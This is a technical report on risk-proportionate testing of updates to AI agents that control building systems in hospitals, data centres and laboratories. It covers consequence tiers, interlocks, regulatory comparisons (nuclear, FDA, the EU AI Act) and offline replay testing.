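# Updating AI agents in safety-critical buildings: testing, shadow operation, limited rollout and verification in proportion to risk

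## AI agents in buildings and the ways they are updated

Large buildings run their heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and related services through a building automation system, which is a network of sensors, controllers and actuators (the motors and valves). Most of these systems follow timetables and rules that an engineer programmed when the building opened. In the past few years, suppliers have begun to put AI agents on top of them. An AI agent is software built on a learned model. It reads a building's data and recommends or carries out actions towards a goal, such as lowering the energy bill while keeping the temperature tolerable.

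A bad decision by such an agent wastes money and leaves people cold in an ordinary office, but it can do much more harm in a hospital, a data centre or a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes. An agent can also change after it passes its acceptance tests, because suppliers retrain these systems, replace the models inside them, rewrite their instructions and expand their permissions. The amount of testing a new version needs before it takes control should depend on the harm a bad version could do.

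### The layers of a building automation system

Building management systems usually have three levels, as in the Security Industry Association's *Intelligent Building Management Systems* (2018). The bottom level consists of field devices such as thermometers, pressure sensors, dampers, valves and fans. The middle level consists of local controllers, small computers that each control a piece of equipment or a few rooms. The top level is the supervisory software, which staff use to read trends, acknowledge alarms and change settings.

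Most of the work happens in control loops, which NIST, the United States standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology is the computing that runs physical equipment. In a control loop, a sensor sends a measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the target value it tries to hold, such as a temperature or air pressure, and sends a correction to an actuator. If a room gets too warm, the controller signals the box that feeds air to that zone to let more through. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process. Loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another. A wrong setpoint near the top can therefore pass down through a chain of controllers that are all working correctly.

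Safety interlocks should sit alongside these layers. An interlock is a separate device or fixed logic that prevents a dangerous state whatever the agent commands, such as a switch that stops a fan when the pressure in a duct climbs too high. NIST explains that engineers in the process industries historically kept safety systems physically and logically separate from the control system, so that a failure in one would not disable the other. Some newer designs combine the two, occasionally in a single device from a single vendor, so an owner who plans to rely on an interlock has to check that the agent cannot reach it. An interlock also acts only at the threshold its designer chose, so the duct switch would not respond to a room that spent all night at slightly the wrong pressure.

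### Where an agent attaches

Agents generally connect at the supervisory level, which is convenient but a little worrying, because an agent there may have the same access as the supervisory workstation unless someone restricts it. According to the online Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), that workstation can query and control any controller or device on the network.

With that access, the agent can advise, by flagging a fault or proposing a change for a person to act on. It can also write setpoints and leave the local controllers to reach them, or command equipment directly, such as by starting a chiller or closing a damper. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) classifies uses by responsibility rather than by type of action. (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning; a large language model is the kind of text-trained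 model behind ChatGPT.) At the first of its four levels, the model recommends and a human decides. At the second, the model produces code or parameters and a human reviews them. At the third, the model acts alone where little is at stake, as with comfort setpoints. At the fourth, it acts alone where safety is at stake, as with emergency ventilation.

That works for comfort, but how much harm a setpoint can do depends on what it controls. The software writes 21 degrees to a meeting room in much the same way as it writes a pressure target to an infectious patient's room.

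### What makes a building safety-critical

A building is safety-critical when a failure of its services can injure people, release something dangerous or stop a service that lives depend on. The four hypothetical cases below illustrate how such failures happen.

In an isolation room for a patient with tuberculosis, fans extract more air than they supply, so that air leaks in from the corridor rather than out into it. If an updated agent slows the extract fan at night to save energy but leaves the supply fan alone, the pressure difference reverses and the patient's air drifts into the corridor. An operating theatre needs higher pressure inside than outside, to keep corridor air away from open wounds, so what an agent learnt in one of these rooms can be dangerous in the other.

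A data hall, the room where the servers stand, needs constant cooling. NIST mentions a simple safeguard: a sensor detects high temperatures in a server room, and staff in a control centre switch on an auxiliary air conditioner. Suppose an agent between the sensor and the staff filters out false alarms, and an update makes it slightly overconfident. If it then dismisses a real warning as a false alarm, nobody starts the auxiliary unit, and the servers overheat and shut down. The agent can contribute to this failure even though it only advises staff and controls no equipment.

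A containment laboratory draws air inwards so that anything that escapes from a flask leaves the room only through filters. After a power cut, the extract fans must start before the supply fans. An update that reverses this order can push unfiltered air out under the doors, perhaps for only a minute, even if every setpoint is correct.

Smoke control differs from most building systems because it is idle most of the time. In a fire, fans blow air into the stairwells to keep smoke out. An agent trained only on data from ordinary days has no examples of fires, so it may treat an open stairwell damper as a heat leak and close it. The fire alarm panel reopens the damper if it has priority over the agent, but if an installer gave the agent higher priority, the damper stays closed and people escaping down the stairs walk into smoke.

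### The kinds of update

An update is any change that can alter the agent's behaviour, whether to its model, prompt, tools, permissions, thresholds, training data or configuration. The definition is broad because any change in the agent's behaviour can affect the air in an isolation room, even if the agent's version number stays the same.

| Kind of update | What it might look like | Who can make it |
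|---|---|---|
| Retrained control policy (the learned rule that turns readings into actions) | After a summer of new data the agent starts cooling two hours earlier | The supplier, or the software itself if it learns on site |
| New base language model | The agent reads the same fault log and recommends a different repair | The model's developer or the agent's supplier |
| Edited prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | "Save energy" moves ahead of "keep humidity steady" | The supplier or the building's staff |
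| New tool or permission | An agent that could only read chiller data can now stop a chiller | The supplier or the owner |
| Changed threshold | The alarm filter needs stronger evidence before it wakes an engineer | The supplier or the building's staff |
| Configuration change | A contractor renames a sensor, and the agent reads the wrong room | Anyone who maintains the building |

A new version number is a poor guide to which updates matter. Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition, a platform of building agents, in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, reports that the platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and that the company's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, has not switched on the autonomous mode. He expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two or three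 years, after which customers will choose when to change. When a customer does, the agent will go from advising to acting, which is among the largest updates an agent can have, even though the model itself may not change.

Retraining is less visible but can change behaviour just as much. Neubauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which further training raised a language model's accuracy at diagnosing faults in air handling units, the large boxes that condition and circulate a building's air, from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The experimenters had to train the model separately to reach similar accuracy on chillers, so good results on one kind of machine did not guarantee good results on another.

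Some updates reach a building without its operator deciding anything, most clearly when the agent uses a hosted language model. The agent's supplier sends questions over the internet to a model it does not own, and the model's developer can replace the model without changing its address. Neubauer and colleagues complain that developers update such models silently, which leaves researchers unable to reproduce their own published results. A hospital's engineer is in an even weaker position, because the hospital's contract is probably with the agent's supplier and not with the developer. Suppliers can avoid this by holding their own copy of a model. For its alarm filter, Honeywell took Nemotron, an openly available model from the chip-maker Nvidia, and trained it on its own engineering knowledge. A supplier with its own copy chooses when to change it, but the operator may still hear about the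 change only afterwards.

AI agents can also change through shared platforms. Jennifer Nuckles, chief executive of the building-software company R-Zero, says in Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) that every building the company connects expands its "intelligence layer". If so, what the software learns in a New York office tower could change its recommendations elsewhere. Honeywell's new control platform, EBI One, draws on Forge Cognition, according to Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026), so a change to Forge Cognition may also affect EBI One. Some agents could also change without a software release. PassiveLogic (2026), which sells autonomous building control, said in July that it aimed to add "learning at the edge", meaning on equipment in the building itself, later in the year.

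These practices conflict with how engineers normally treat operational technology, which often lasts 10 to 15 years. NIST advises that both the vendor and the end user should test a software update thoroughly before installation, that changes should be incremental, and that owners should plan outages days or weeks ahead. All of this advice depends on the operator knowing that an update is coming.

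### How far deployment has gone

Published evidence and sales announcements differ widely on how ready AI agents are for use in buildings. In a September 2026 review, Neubauer and colleagues coded 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models for HVAC. To count as ready for adoption, a study had to show sustained or repeated use in routine operation, under human oversight and without giving the model independent authority over safety-critical actions. None of the studies met this standard. Three were "near-term", meaning that the researchers had shown the idea to be feasible but still had field validation or integration work to do. The other 63 were research only.

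Four papers reported pilots in real buildings, but two of them described the same office trial. Of the 15 papers on control, 12 reported only simulations. One of these, on a hospital's chillers, was presented as a field study, but its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant. The simulated saving over an expert's control policy was 1.9%. No paper reported a language model acting alone on anything safety-critical. A single reviewer did all the coding, and a second might have applied the label "near-term" differently, but it seems unlikely that this would have changed a count of zero to a large one.

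Honeywell is piloting Forge Cognition at Nvidia's Voyager headquarters, a Dubai hotel, a Singapore shopping mall, Vanderbilt University and two Honeywell campuses, and could sell it to more than 300,000 existing customer sites, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). The company claims a reduction of up to 90% in unnecessary building-management alerts at Voyager. It also cites energy savings there of close to 10%, but Lichtenberg points out that it has only identified these savings, not yet achieved them.

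Trane Technologies, a large maker of heating and cooling equipment, bought the Montréal company BrainBox AI at the start of 2025. When the two opened a joint laboratory in May 2026, BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that their network included more than 68,000 buildings. BrainBox claims its software cuts utility costs by up to 25%.

Noda (2026), a Washington start-up, announced a platform that finds faults, fixes them and verifies the financial result "without requiring human intervention". *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* (Russo, 2026) reports a portfolio of 1,200 buildings, based on the company's own figures. Noda's chief executive, Kate Henningsen, told Russo that the technology had been only about 32 percent accurate a year earlier. She meant this as a measure of progress, and it is one, but it also means that buildings that adopted the product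 early have run some very different versions of it.

R-Zero's hospital work comes closest to a safety-critical building. *As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use* (Russo, 2026) describes the company's internal study at a 521,000-square-foot facility of a children's hospital system in California, where its software adjusted ventilation to occupancy. R-Zero reports that this cut HVAC energy by 30% and saved 23,000 kilowatt-hours. If both figures are right, the baseline was about 77,000 kilowatt-hours, or 0.15 per square foot, which is far too little for a year of heating and cooling in a hospital building. The saving must come from a small part of the building, a short period, or both. R-Zero's later description of its hospital work, in Climate Control News, concerns administrative areas, where a mistake would make offices stuffy.

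The two pictures differ so much partly because of timing and selection. Neubauer and colleagues searched for papers indexed by the end of March 2026, before any of these announcements, and deliberately excluded preprints and vendor demonstrations. They say that their findings put no bound on the field as a whole.

Method explains more, because the review covers language models and many commercial products control equipment by other means. BrainBox launched its software in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The algorithms demonstrated to BetaKit, which start cooling early when the forecast is hot and run the chillers less when a crowd leaves, do not need a language model. PassiveLogic's controller uses a physics-based model of the building. Encycle (2026) describes its assistant as a mixture of language models, machine learning and expert systems (an older technique that applies hand-written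 rules). In products like these, the language model may only handle questions typed by staff, while another part of the system controls the valves.

Field evidence is also limited for methods other than language models. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control, many of them using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Eighteen were simulation only, and five reached physical hardware or a working facility. They worked from abstracts, so the exact split may be off. They also cite an earlier review in which under a quarter of reinforcement-learning studies of building climate control reached a real building. The commercial products may well work, but their makers have published little that would let an outsider check. A count of connected buildings is a poor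 guide to how many let an agent act, or what the agent can control.

Venkatarayalu, who sells control systems, told Lichtenberg, "I wouldn't deploy these agents without my control system in place." He has a commercial interest in saying this, but it agrees with the research. Commercial pressure on building owners, however, favors less caution. By Henningsen's account, building staff carry out only 15 percent of AI-generated recommendations. If that is even roughly right, agents that only give advice will miss most of the promised savings, and owners will want agents that act.

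### The stages of the update pathway

The update pathway is the sequence of stages that a new version must pass before and after it takes control. The version in service is the agent or conventional controller currently in control, and the candidate version is the updated agent that has not yet fully taken over. The owner first assigns the update to a consequence tier, a class defined by the worst credible harm, which determines the stages that follow. An offline test runs the candidate on recorded or scripted cases with no connection to live equipment. Simulation may use a digital twin, a model of a particular building that is kept up to date with live sensor data. Shadow operation gives the candidate live data and records its commands without carrying them out. Limited rollout first gives the candidate control over a small share of the equipment, hours or buildings. Post-update verification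 is the testing and monitoring that confirm the building still does what it must, and rollback returns control to the previous version.

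## Ranking a change by the harm it could do

The owner should choose a consequence tier based only on how much damage the new version of an AI agent could do. Engineers usually define risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. But the owner has to choose the tier before anyone knows whether the new version is good or bad, and the tests are supposed to measure how likely it is to fail. If a supplier could argue that its update needs little testing because it is unlikely to fail, the amount of testing would depend on a result that nobody has yet.

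The "worst credible harm" that defines a tier depends on how many other failures assessors assume will coincide with a bad version. A workable limit is one ordinary failure, such as a stuck damper or an engineer who misses an alarm. Nearly every update looks harmless if assessors assume no other failures, but any update could burn the building down if they assume five.

### Four factors that set the consequence

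Severity is the size of the harm. A stuffy meeting room is a nuisance, a server outage can stop a business, and an infected patient may die. People will mostly argue about which of these harms a particular update could cause.

Reversibility matters separately, because rollback restores the software but does not undo what it has already done. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about ordinary failures. Heating and cooling a building at the same time wastes energy that cannot be recovered, and rapid setpoint changes wear out equipment even if someone corrects them later. The paper also includes lost trust, since operators often switch off a system that has made occupants uncomfortable. Rollback cannot undo an infection either, and an infection is a much more serious harm.

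Time determines whether staff can prevent the harm or only cut it short. The margin they have is

margin = time from fault to harm − (time to detect + time to override)

and they can prevent the harm only if the margin is positive. Suppose a faulty update turns off the heating in an office. The room takes three hours to become unpleasant, an alarm sounds after 30 minutes, and an engineer needs 10 minutes to take back control, so the margin is 140 minutes. Now suppose an isolation room loses its inward airflow. Contaminated air reaches the corridor in a minute, the pressure alarm waits a minute so that an open door does not set it off, and the engineer still needs 10 minutes. The margin is minus 10 minutes, and the engineer can only end a leak that has already happened. These figures are invented, but an owner can measure the real ones. The same concern appears in CISA's *Principles for the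 Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Reach is the number of rooms, machines or buildings that change at once. It matters partly because it can defeat redundancy. Two chillers that each fail independently on 1% of days fail together on about 0.01% of days. If the same bad version runs both, they can fail together as often as one does. Reach also grows with the number of customers a supplier has. If a new version mishandled the layout of one building in a thousand, releasing it simultaneously to all 68,000 buildings in Trane and BrainBox's network would give 68 of them the same fault.

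An update can also affect systems that nobody changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems in a chain. The supplier of the first, which scores patients' risk before surgery, recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. A ward monitor uses that score to set its alarm thresholds. After the update, the monitor receives inputs unlike those its supplier validated it on, and may perform worse. Similarly, if an updated agent in a plant room raises the temperature of the chilled water to save energy, the cooling coils may no longer be cold enough to dry the operating theatres' air.

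An owner can combine the factors by starting from severity and letting the other three raise the tier but never lower it. A comfortable margin shouldn't lower the tier because it depends on alarms and staff performing as planned, which they may not do when an update goes wrong. A change to office temperatures that a supplier releases to a thousand sites at once would go up a tier. The supplier can avoid the higher tier by releasing the change to a few sites at a time, which owners should prefer anyway.

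### Why the tier should follow what the agent can actuate

The size of a change to an agent is a poor guide to how much testing it needs, though software teams often test major versions for longer than patches. A programmer might rewrite 40,000 lines of the agent's charting code without affecting a single fan, but one new line in the prompt that prioritizes saving energy over controlling humidity could change what the agent does in every room it controls.

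CERRE describes a similar case from recruitment, in which an employer uses the supplier's settings screen to adjust the scoring weights in a system that ranks job applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risks can shift even though the code and the training data have not changed. Michaels gives examples from buildings in *It's Time to Treat New York's AI Building Systems the Same as Fire Systems*, including a cloud update that alters alarm thresholds and a supplier's "optimization" that trims fan speeds.

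A better guide is the list of points that the agent can write to after the update. An owner can get this list from the building automation system's access settings without understanding the model. The most dangerous point on the list determines the update's tier, even if the developer intended only a trivial change.

This is strict on small fixes because a language model's instructions for one task can affect how it does another. A sentence added to improve the agent's reports can also influence its choice of damper position. Owners who find this too burdensome can have a separate agent with read-only access write the reports. The supplier can then edit the reporting agent's prompt every week with little formal process.

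A limit on what the agent can do counts in the ranking only if something other than the agent enforces it. If a local controller rejects any office setpoint outside 19 to 25 degrees, the owner can rely on that range. An instruction in the prompt to stay within that range is much weaker, because the next update may change the instruction or how well the model follows it.

Agents that only advise are hard to rank because they control no equipment but can still contribute to serious harm, as with the alarm filter in the data hall. CISA's guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts failures in an industrial generator. The agencies require reliable detection, but the only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. Failing to warn staff that a generator is about to fail seems worse by any measure of harm. If that generator is a hospital's standby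 supply, nobody may discover the error until the next power cut. Where staff rely on an agent's output instead of checking for themselves, the output should be assigned the same tier as the equipment it concerns.

### Four consequence tiers

The table below is this report's own synthesis, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. Smaller organisations will have to combine some of the approver roles.

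| Tier | What the agent can affect | Stages before full control | After the change | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only output | Reports, charts and suggestions that staff check before acting | Offline test | Staff check a sample of outputs for the first few weeks | Controls engineer |
| 2. Bounded comfort and energy setpoints | Temperatures, timetables and lighting, within limits that a local controller enforces | Offline test, simulation, limited rollout to a few zones | Checks on comfort, energy and equipment wear; rollback within hours | Facilities manager |
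| 3. Settings that can interrupt a critical service | Cooling for servers, operating theatres or medicine stores, and any plant they share | Offline test, simulation in a digital twin, shadow operation, limited rollout with an engineer on duty | Functional tests of the service and continuous monitoring; rehearsed rollback within minutes | Head of engineering and the manager of the service at risk |
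| 4. Life-safety functions | Airflow in isolation rooms and containment laboratories, smoke control | All the tier 3 stages, a test of every relevant interlock, and a limited rollout that starts in an empty room with a person confirming each command | Measurements in every affected room; automatic return to the conventional controller if a limit fails | Both tier 3 approvers and an independent specialist in infection control, biosafety or fire safety, who has a veto |

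Who approves an update depends on its tier, because the people who gain from an update are often not the ones it could hurt. An energy manager gets credit for a lower bill, but the theatre manager has to cancel surgery if the cooling stops. The supplier provides evidence at every tier but should never approve its own update.

Some practitioners already use a simpler version of this. According to Digital Construction Week's *AI and Digital Twins*, the consultancy One Creative Environments lets software make frequent, low-risk adjustments within agreed tolerances, such as to lighting and temperature, but requires a person to authorise decisions that affect safety, compliance or the life of equipment. Treating temperature changes as low-risk is reasonable in an office, but in a vaccine store they belong in tier 3.

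Language models may be unsuitable for tier 4 altogether. CISA and its partners write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The stages in the last row therefore apply mainly to other kinds of agents, and passing them does not entitle a supplier to deploy. The boundary between tiers 3 and 4 is less firm than it looks in the table. Cooling for a data hall is normally tier 3, but if the servers run a city's ambulance dispatch, the owner has good reason to treat it as tier 4.

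### Three updates at one hospital

For example, a hospital might run its office wing, operating department and twelve isolation rooms on one building automation system. The system's supplier proposes three updates in one month.

Update A rewords the operators' daily summary. A separate agent with read-only access writes it, and alarms still go straight to the operators' panel. The worst credible result is a confusing sentence that sends an engineer to the wrong plant room, so the update belongs in tier 1. The supplier runs the new version on old logs and the controls engineer compares the summaries, which takes a day or two. If the operators were in the habit of reading the summary instead of the alarm panel, the hospital would have to rank the update higher.

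Update B retrains the chiller policy for the office wing on last summer's data. The wing has its own chiller, and a local controller limits the temperatures the agent can request. A bad policy could cause a warm afternoon, a larger bill and some extra wear on the compressor, and staff would have hours to notice. The update is tier 2, but it would move to tier 3 if the wing shared chilled water with the operating theatres.

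Update C lets the agent change the supply and exhaust airflow in the isolation rooms, where until now it could only read the measurements. The model and prompt are unchanged. Suppose each room receives 400 cubic metres of air an hour and the exhaust fan removes 500. The other 100 cubic metres come in from the corridor. If the agent cuts the exhaust by a quarter to save energy, the fan removes only 375, and 25 cubic metres an hour leak into the corridor. The harm is severe and may be irreversible, the margin is negative, and all twelve rooms could change together. Update C is therefore tier 4, and the infection-control specialist can refuse it.

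Update B changes far more of the software than update C, which might be a single ticked box on a permissions screen. A hospital that based its testing on the size of the change would spend weeks testing the update to the office chiller and approve the one to the isolation rooms in an afternoon.

### Whether interlocks make heavy staging unnecessary

Zech and colleagues write that safety-critical failures are rare in building automation because walls and floors warm and cool slowly, interlocks prevent dangerous states, and building codes require protective measures. For update B, this is a good argument that the full set of checks would be excessive, and it is why tier 2 does not require shadow operation.

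Zech and colleagues want engineers to validate every control action against physical limits before deployment, because even minor failures have lasting effects. They also recommend starting in simulation, deploying cautiously and monitoring closely.

Their evidence for rarity is fairly thin too. They draw on two Austrian research projects on heating, ventilation, air conditioning and lighting, state that they claim no formal empirical method, and do not count failures. They are probably right about offices and lecture rooms, but a hospital cannot infer much from this about its isolation rooms. Even a long record without accidents would come largely from conventional controllers, whose rules engineers seldom change, so it would be weak evidence about agents that change every few months.

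Thermal inertia protects some rooms much better than others. If an office gives off 20 watts of heat per square metre and a data hall gives off 1,000, the same concrete and furniture will warm fifty times faster in the data hall, so a drift of one degree an hour in the office becomes one degree every 72 seconds in the data hall. Thermal inertia gives no protection against a pressure fault, because air changes direction almost as soon as the balance between the fans changes.

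Interlocks are more useful here, but each one covers only a danger that its designer foresaw. Update C's isolation rooms, for example, might have one interlock that trips if the exhaust falls below 350 cubic metres an hour, in case the exhaust fan breaks, and another that trips if the supply rises above 450, in case the supply fan runs too fast. The agent's settings of 375 for the exhaust and 400 for the supply would trip neither interlock, but air would still leak out of the room because the supply exceeds the exhaust.

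The hospital should add an interlock that measures the pressure difference itself, and this may well be the best use of its money before update C. But the interlock would not catch every failure. An agent could hold all twelve rooms barely on the safe side of the new threshold all night, so that every opened door lets air escape. It could also restart the same bad command each time the interlock resets. CISA and its partners warn that adding an AI system to an operational network inevitably creates new failure states. Staged testing is a way to find the ones that nobody has listed.

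An interlock can justify a shorter pathway within a tier if it covers the particular hazard, the agent cannot change it, and someone has tested it recently. It should not lower the tier, because the tier describes what happens if the protection fails.

### How other industries grade changes

Nuclear operators have to answer a similar question whenever they alter a plant. Under the US regulation 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a licensed reactor may make some changes on its own authority but needs a licence amendment for others. The rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), defines a change to include anything that affects a design function or the "method of performing or controlling the function". New control software can therefore count as a change even if the pumps it controls stay the same.

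The operator must get an amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. Four apply if the change would cause a more than minimal increase in the frequency of a known accident, the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two apply if the change could create a type of accident, or a result of a malfunction, that the plant's safety analysis has not considered. The last two apply if the change exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, or departs from the approved method of safety analysis. An operator that decides it needs no amendment must write down why, and must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every 24 months.

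Update C would fail this test on novelty alone, since an agent reversing the airflow while both fans run normally would be a new kind of accident for the hospital. The criterion on methods is also worth borrowing, because if a supplier changes its simulator in the same month as its agent, a worse agent can get a better score and nobody will know which change caused it.

The meaning of "minimal" has been disputed. NRC (1999) staff papers describe an older form of the rule, which depended on whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". They also describe a proposal to delete that term and allow minimal increases. The staff proposed to treat an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory guideline. Staff and industry agreed on the 10% figure, but an NRC advisory committee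 objected that it lacked sufficient justification.

Each increase of that size leaves 90% of the remaining gap, so twelve in a row would leave about 28% of the original gap (0.9¹²). A reactor operator might take decades to make twelve such changes, but a supplier that updates its agent every month could make them in a year. Owners should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed baseline as well as with the version in service.

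The nuclear rule is hard to copy in full because it depends on a long safety analysis report that lists the plant's accidents and safety functions. Few buildings have a comparable report, so most owners would lack a baseline for judging a "minimal increase." The four tiers require less documentation, but a hospital could still write a short equivalent for its isolation rooms that lists each room's safe pressure and the ways that pressure could be lost.

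Makers of AI-enabled medical devices know from the start that they will keep changing them, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the intended modifications and how the maker will develop and test them, and it includes an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new submission each time. Modifications outside the plan go through the ordinary process.

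A hospital could use the same arrangement for update B, although the FDA does not regulate chillers. The supplier would agree to retrain the policy every spring on data from the same sensors, run the same tests and keep the same temperature limits. The facilities manager would approve this plan once, and the supplier would still run the tests every year. The plan could not be used for update C, because it covers retraining but not new permissions.

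Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, a modification starts with an impact analysis. In outline, engineers work out which hazards and safety functions the modification could affect, return to the earliest stage of the safety work that it affects, and repeat the work from there. How much they repeat depends on the analysis and on the safety integrity level, which rates, on a four-step scale, how reliable a safety function has to be.

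Impact analysis is close to a consequence tier, but it assumes that an engineer can trace a change through the system. An engineer can do this for a few lines of interlock logic. After a neural network is retrained, however, any of its outputs may have changed slightly, and nobody can list which of those changes matter. The analysis would then have to cover everything the agent can write to, which is already the rule for assigning tiers.

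### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems need a conformity assessment, which *Article 3* defines as the process of demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Under *Recital 128*, changes in a system that keeps learning in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

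This resembles the FDA's plan and would require only light scrutiny of update B for the same reason. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects who bears the burden of later ones. It also warns that the behaviour of a chain of systems can change even when every update stays within its own plan.

These provisions matter only if a building agent is high-risk. Zech and colleagues say that the Act classifies building AI as low-risk, but they cite the whole Act rather than a particular provision. They later say that the Act requires transparency, logging and human oversight for certain building automation systems, which is hard to reconcile with their first claim.

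The high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One of the Act's recitals gives fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example. The claim by Zech and colleagues is therefore too broad, even if it holds for most software that saves energy in offices. The annex does not list hospital ventilation as such, so Update C, the most dangerous of the three updates, could fall outside the high-risk rules unless the agent is part of a regulated product.

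The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the recitals, a system intended solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience has no safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose.

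A supplier could therefore describe its agent as an energy optimiser and argue that it has no safety function, even if it controls an exhaust fan. The part of the definition about failure might still cover the agent. The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification may settle such cases, but they were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. In June, CERRE described the guidelines on substantial modification as still in development.

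The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. Suppliers will therefore have a reason to describe later updates as insignificant, or to leave an old version running when a better one exists.

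### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA's guidance applies more directly to AI agents in buildings than any of these rules do. Its definition of operational technology includes building management and fire control systems, and it covers both language models and other machine learning. The guidance recommends that operators test an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic non-production systems, and only then in live operation. It also recommends treating AI like any other new operational technology, with checks for delays, compatibility and effects on safety.

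The agencies also distinguish between AI that advises and AI that acts. Recommendations from AI that advises can go through the operator's existing change management process, so that an engineer reviews a proposed setpoint like any other change. Where AI updates control logic itself, the agencies want points at which a person can intervene, using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors. Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control when the system's outputs become unsafe or too poor.

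The recommendations include negotiating contracts that require suppliers to give explicit details of AI features and let the operator decide when to disable them. Suppliers should also disclose any signs they find that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For a hospital that learns about updates only after they are made, these contract terms may be more useful than another test.

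In their voluntary guidance, the agencies recommend regularly updating and validating AI models and refining them with new operational data, but they do not rank updates by potential harm. For example, they do not distinguish between retraining a model that controls an office chiller and giving an agent new control over isolation rooms.

Local inspection does not fill the gap either, at least in New York. In an opinion piece, Michaels, a graduate student, says that the city does not require inspection of AI control software in private buildings, so inspectors would not see a cloud update made months after the tenants move in. She suggests third-party audits of high-risk systems before occupancy and after "major updates", modelled on the repeat inspections for fire safety systems. She does not define "major", and an inspector who judged updates by the amount of new code would probably never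 look at update C.

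## Offline tests on recorded cases

Every consequence tier starts with an offline test because it requires few resources and cannot hurt anyone. Replaying recorded cases is good at catching plainly wrong commands. It is much worse at showing how a building would respond to the new agent's commands, because the recorded temperatures and pressures resulted from another controller's decisions.

### From frozen version to release decision

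Update C would let the hospital's agent change the airflow in twelve isolation rooms. The supplier first freezes the candidate by fixing the versions of its model, prompt, tools and settings, and by copying any manuals and point lists the agent can look up. Otherwise an edited manual could cause a difference that looks like a fault in the agent. The supplier also needs to fix the date that the agent treats as the present. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026), which tests agents that schedule household appliances on archived prices and weather, ties words like "today" to a declared date instead of the computer's clock.

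The hospital and the supplier then collect cases from ordinary days, past incidents and near-misses, such as a night when a stuck damper almost reversed a room's airflow. Engineers have to script fires and power cuts if the building has never had one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends freezing such a collection as a regression suite, a set of tests that is rerun after changes to show whether anything got worse. It recommends a rerun after a new model, a new prompt template or a major change to the documents the system consults. A building owner should add new permissions to that list, because update C changes only permissions.

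Software then feeds the candidate the recorded readings and answers its requests from the record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay. The candidate gets the same tool results as the old version, so engineers can compare the two at each step and in their final verdicts. Mock replay fails when the candidate asks for something the old version never looked up. This is less of a problem for building agents than for most, because the automation system usually logs its sensors whether or not an agent reads them.

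Replay is also the practical way to turn an incident into a test, because running the agent again rarely reproduces the failure. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that runs new code at chosen points and uses recorded results for everything else. On six recorded failures, its tests flagged every version that lacked a fix and accepted the fixed ones. Six failures is a small sample, and many of the fixes a building needs will be to the model's judgement. Testing those fixes by replay requires calling the model again, which introduces some randomness.

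An ordinary program then compares the candidate's commands with fixed limits. *ThermoLLM* (2026), an experimental language-model controller for office temperatures, accepts heating setpoints from 12 to 23.25 degrees and cooling setpoints from 23.25 to 30, and switches to simple rules if the model outputs anything else. A heating setpoint of 12 with a cooling setpoint of 30 would pass, but it would leave a ward very cold in winter. Engineers therefore also compare the candidate with the version in service and examine the cases where the two differ most. For update C, the most useful limit covers both fans together. For example, if exhaust must exceed supply by at least 50 cubic metres an hour, the program can reject a candidate that sets exhaust to 375 and supply to 400 without running a simulation.

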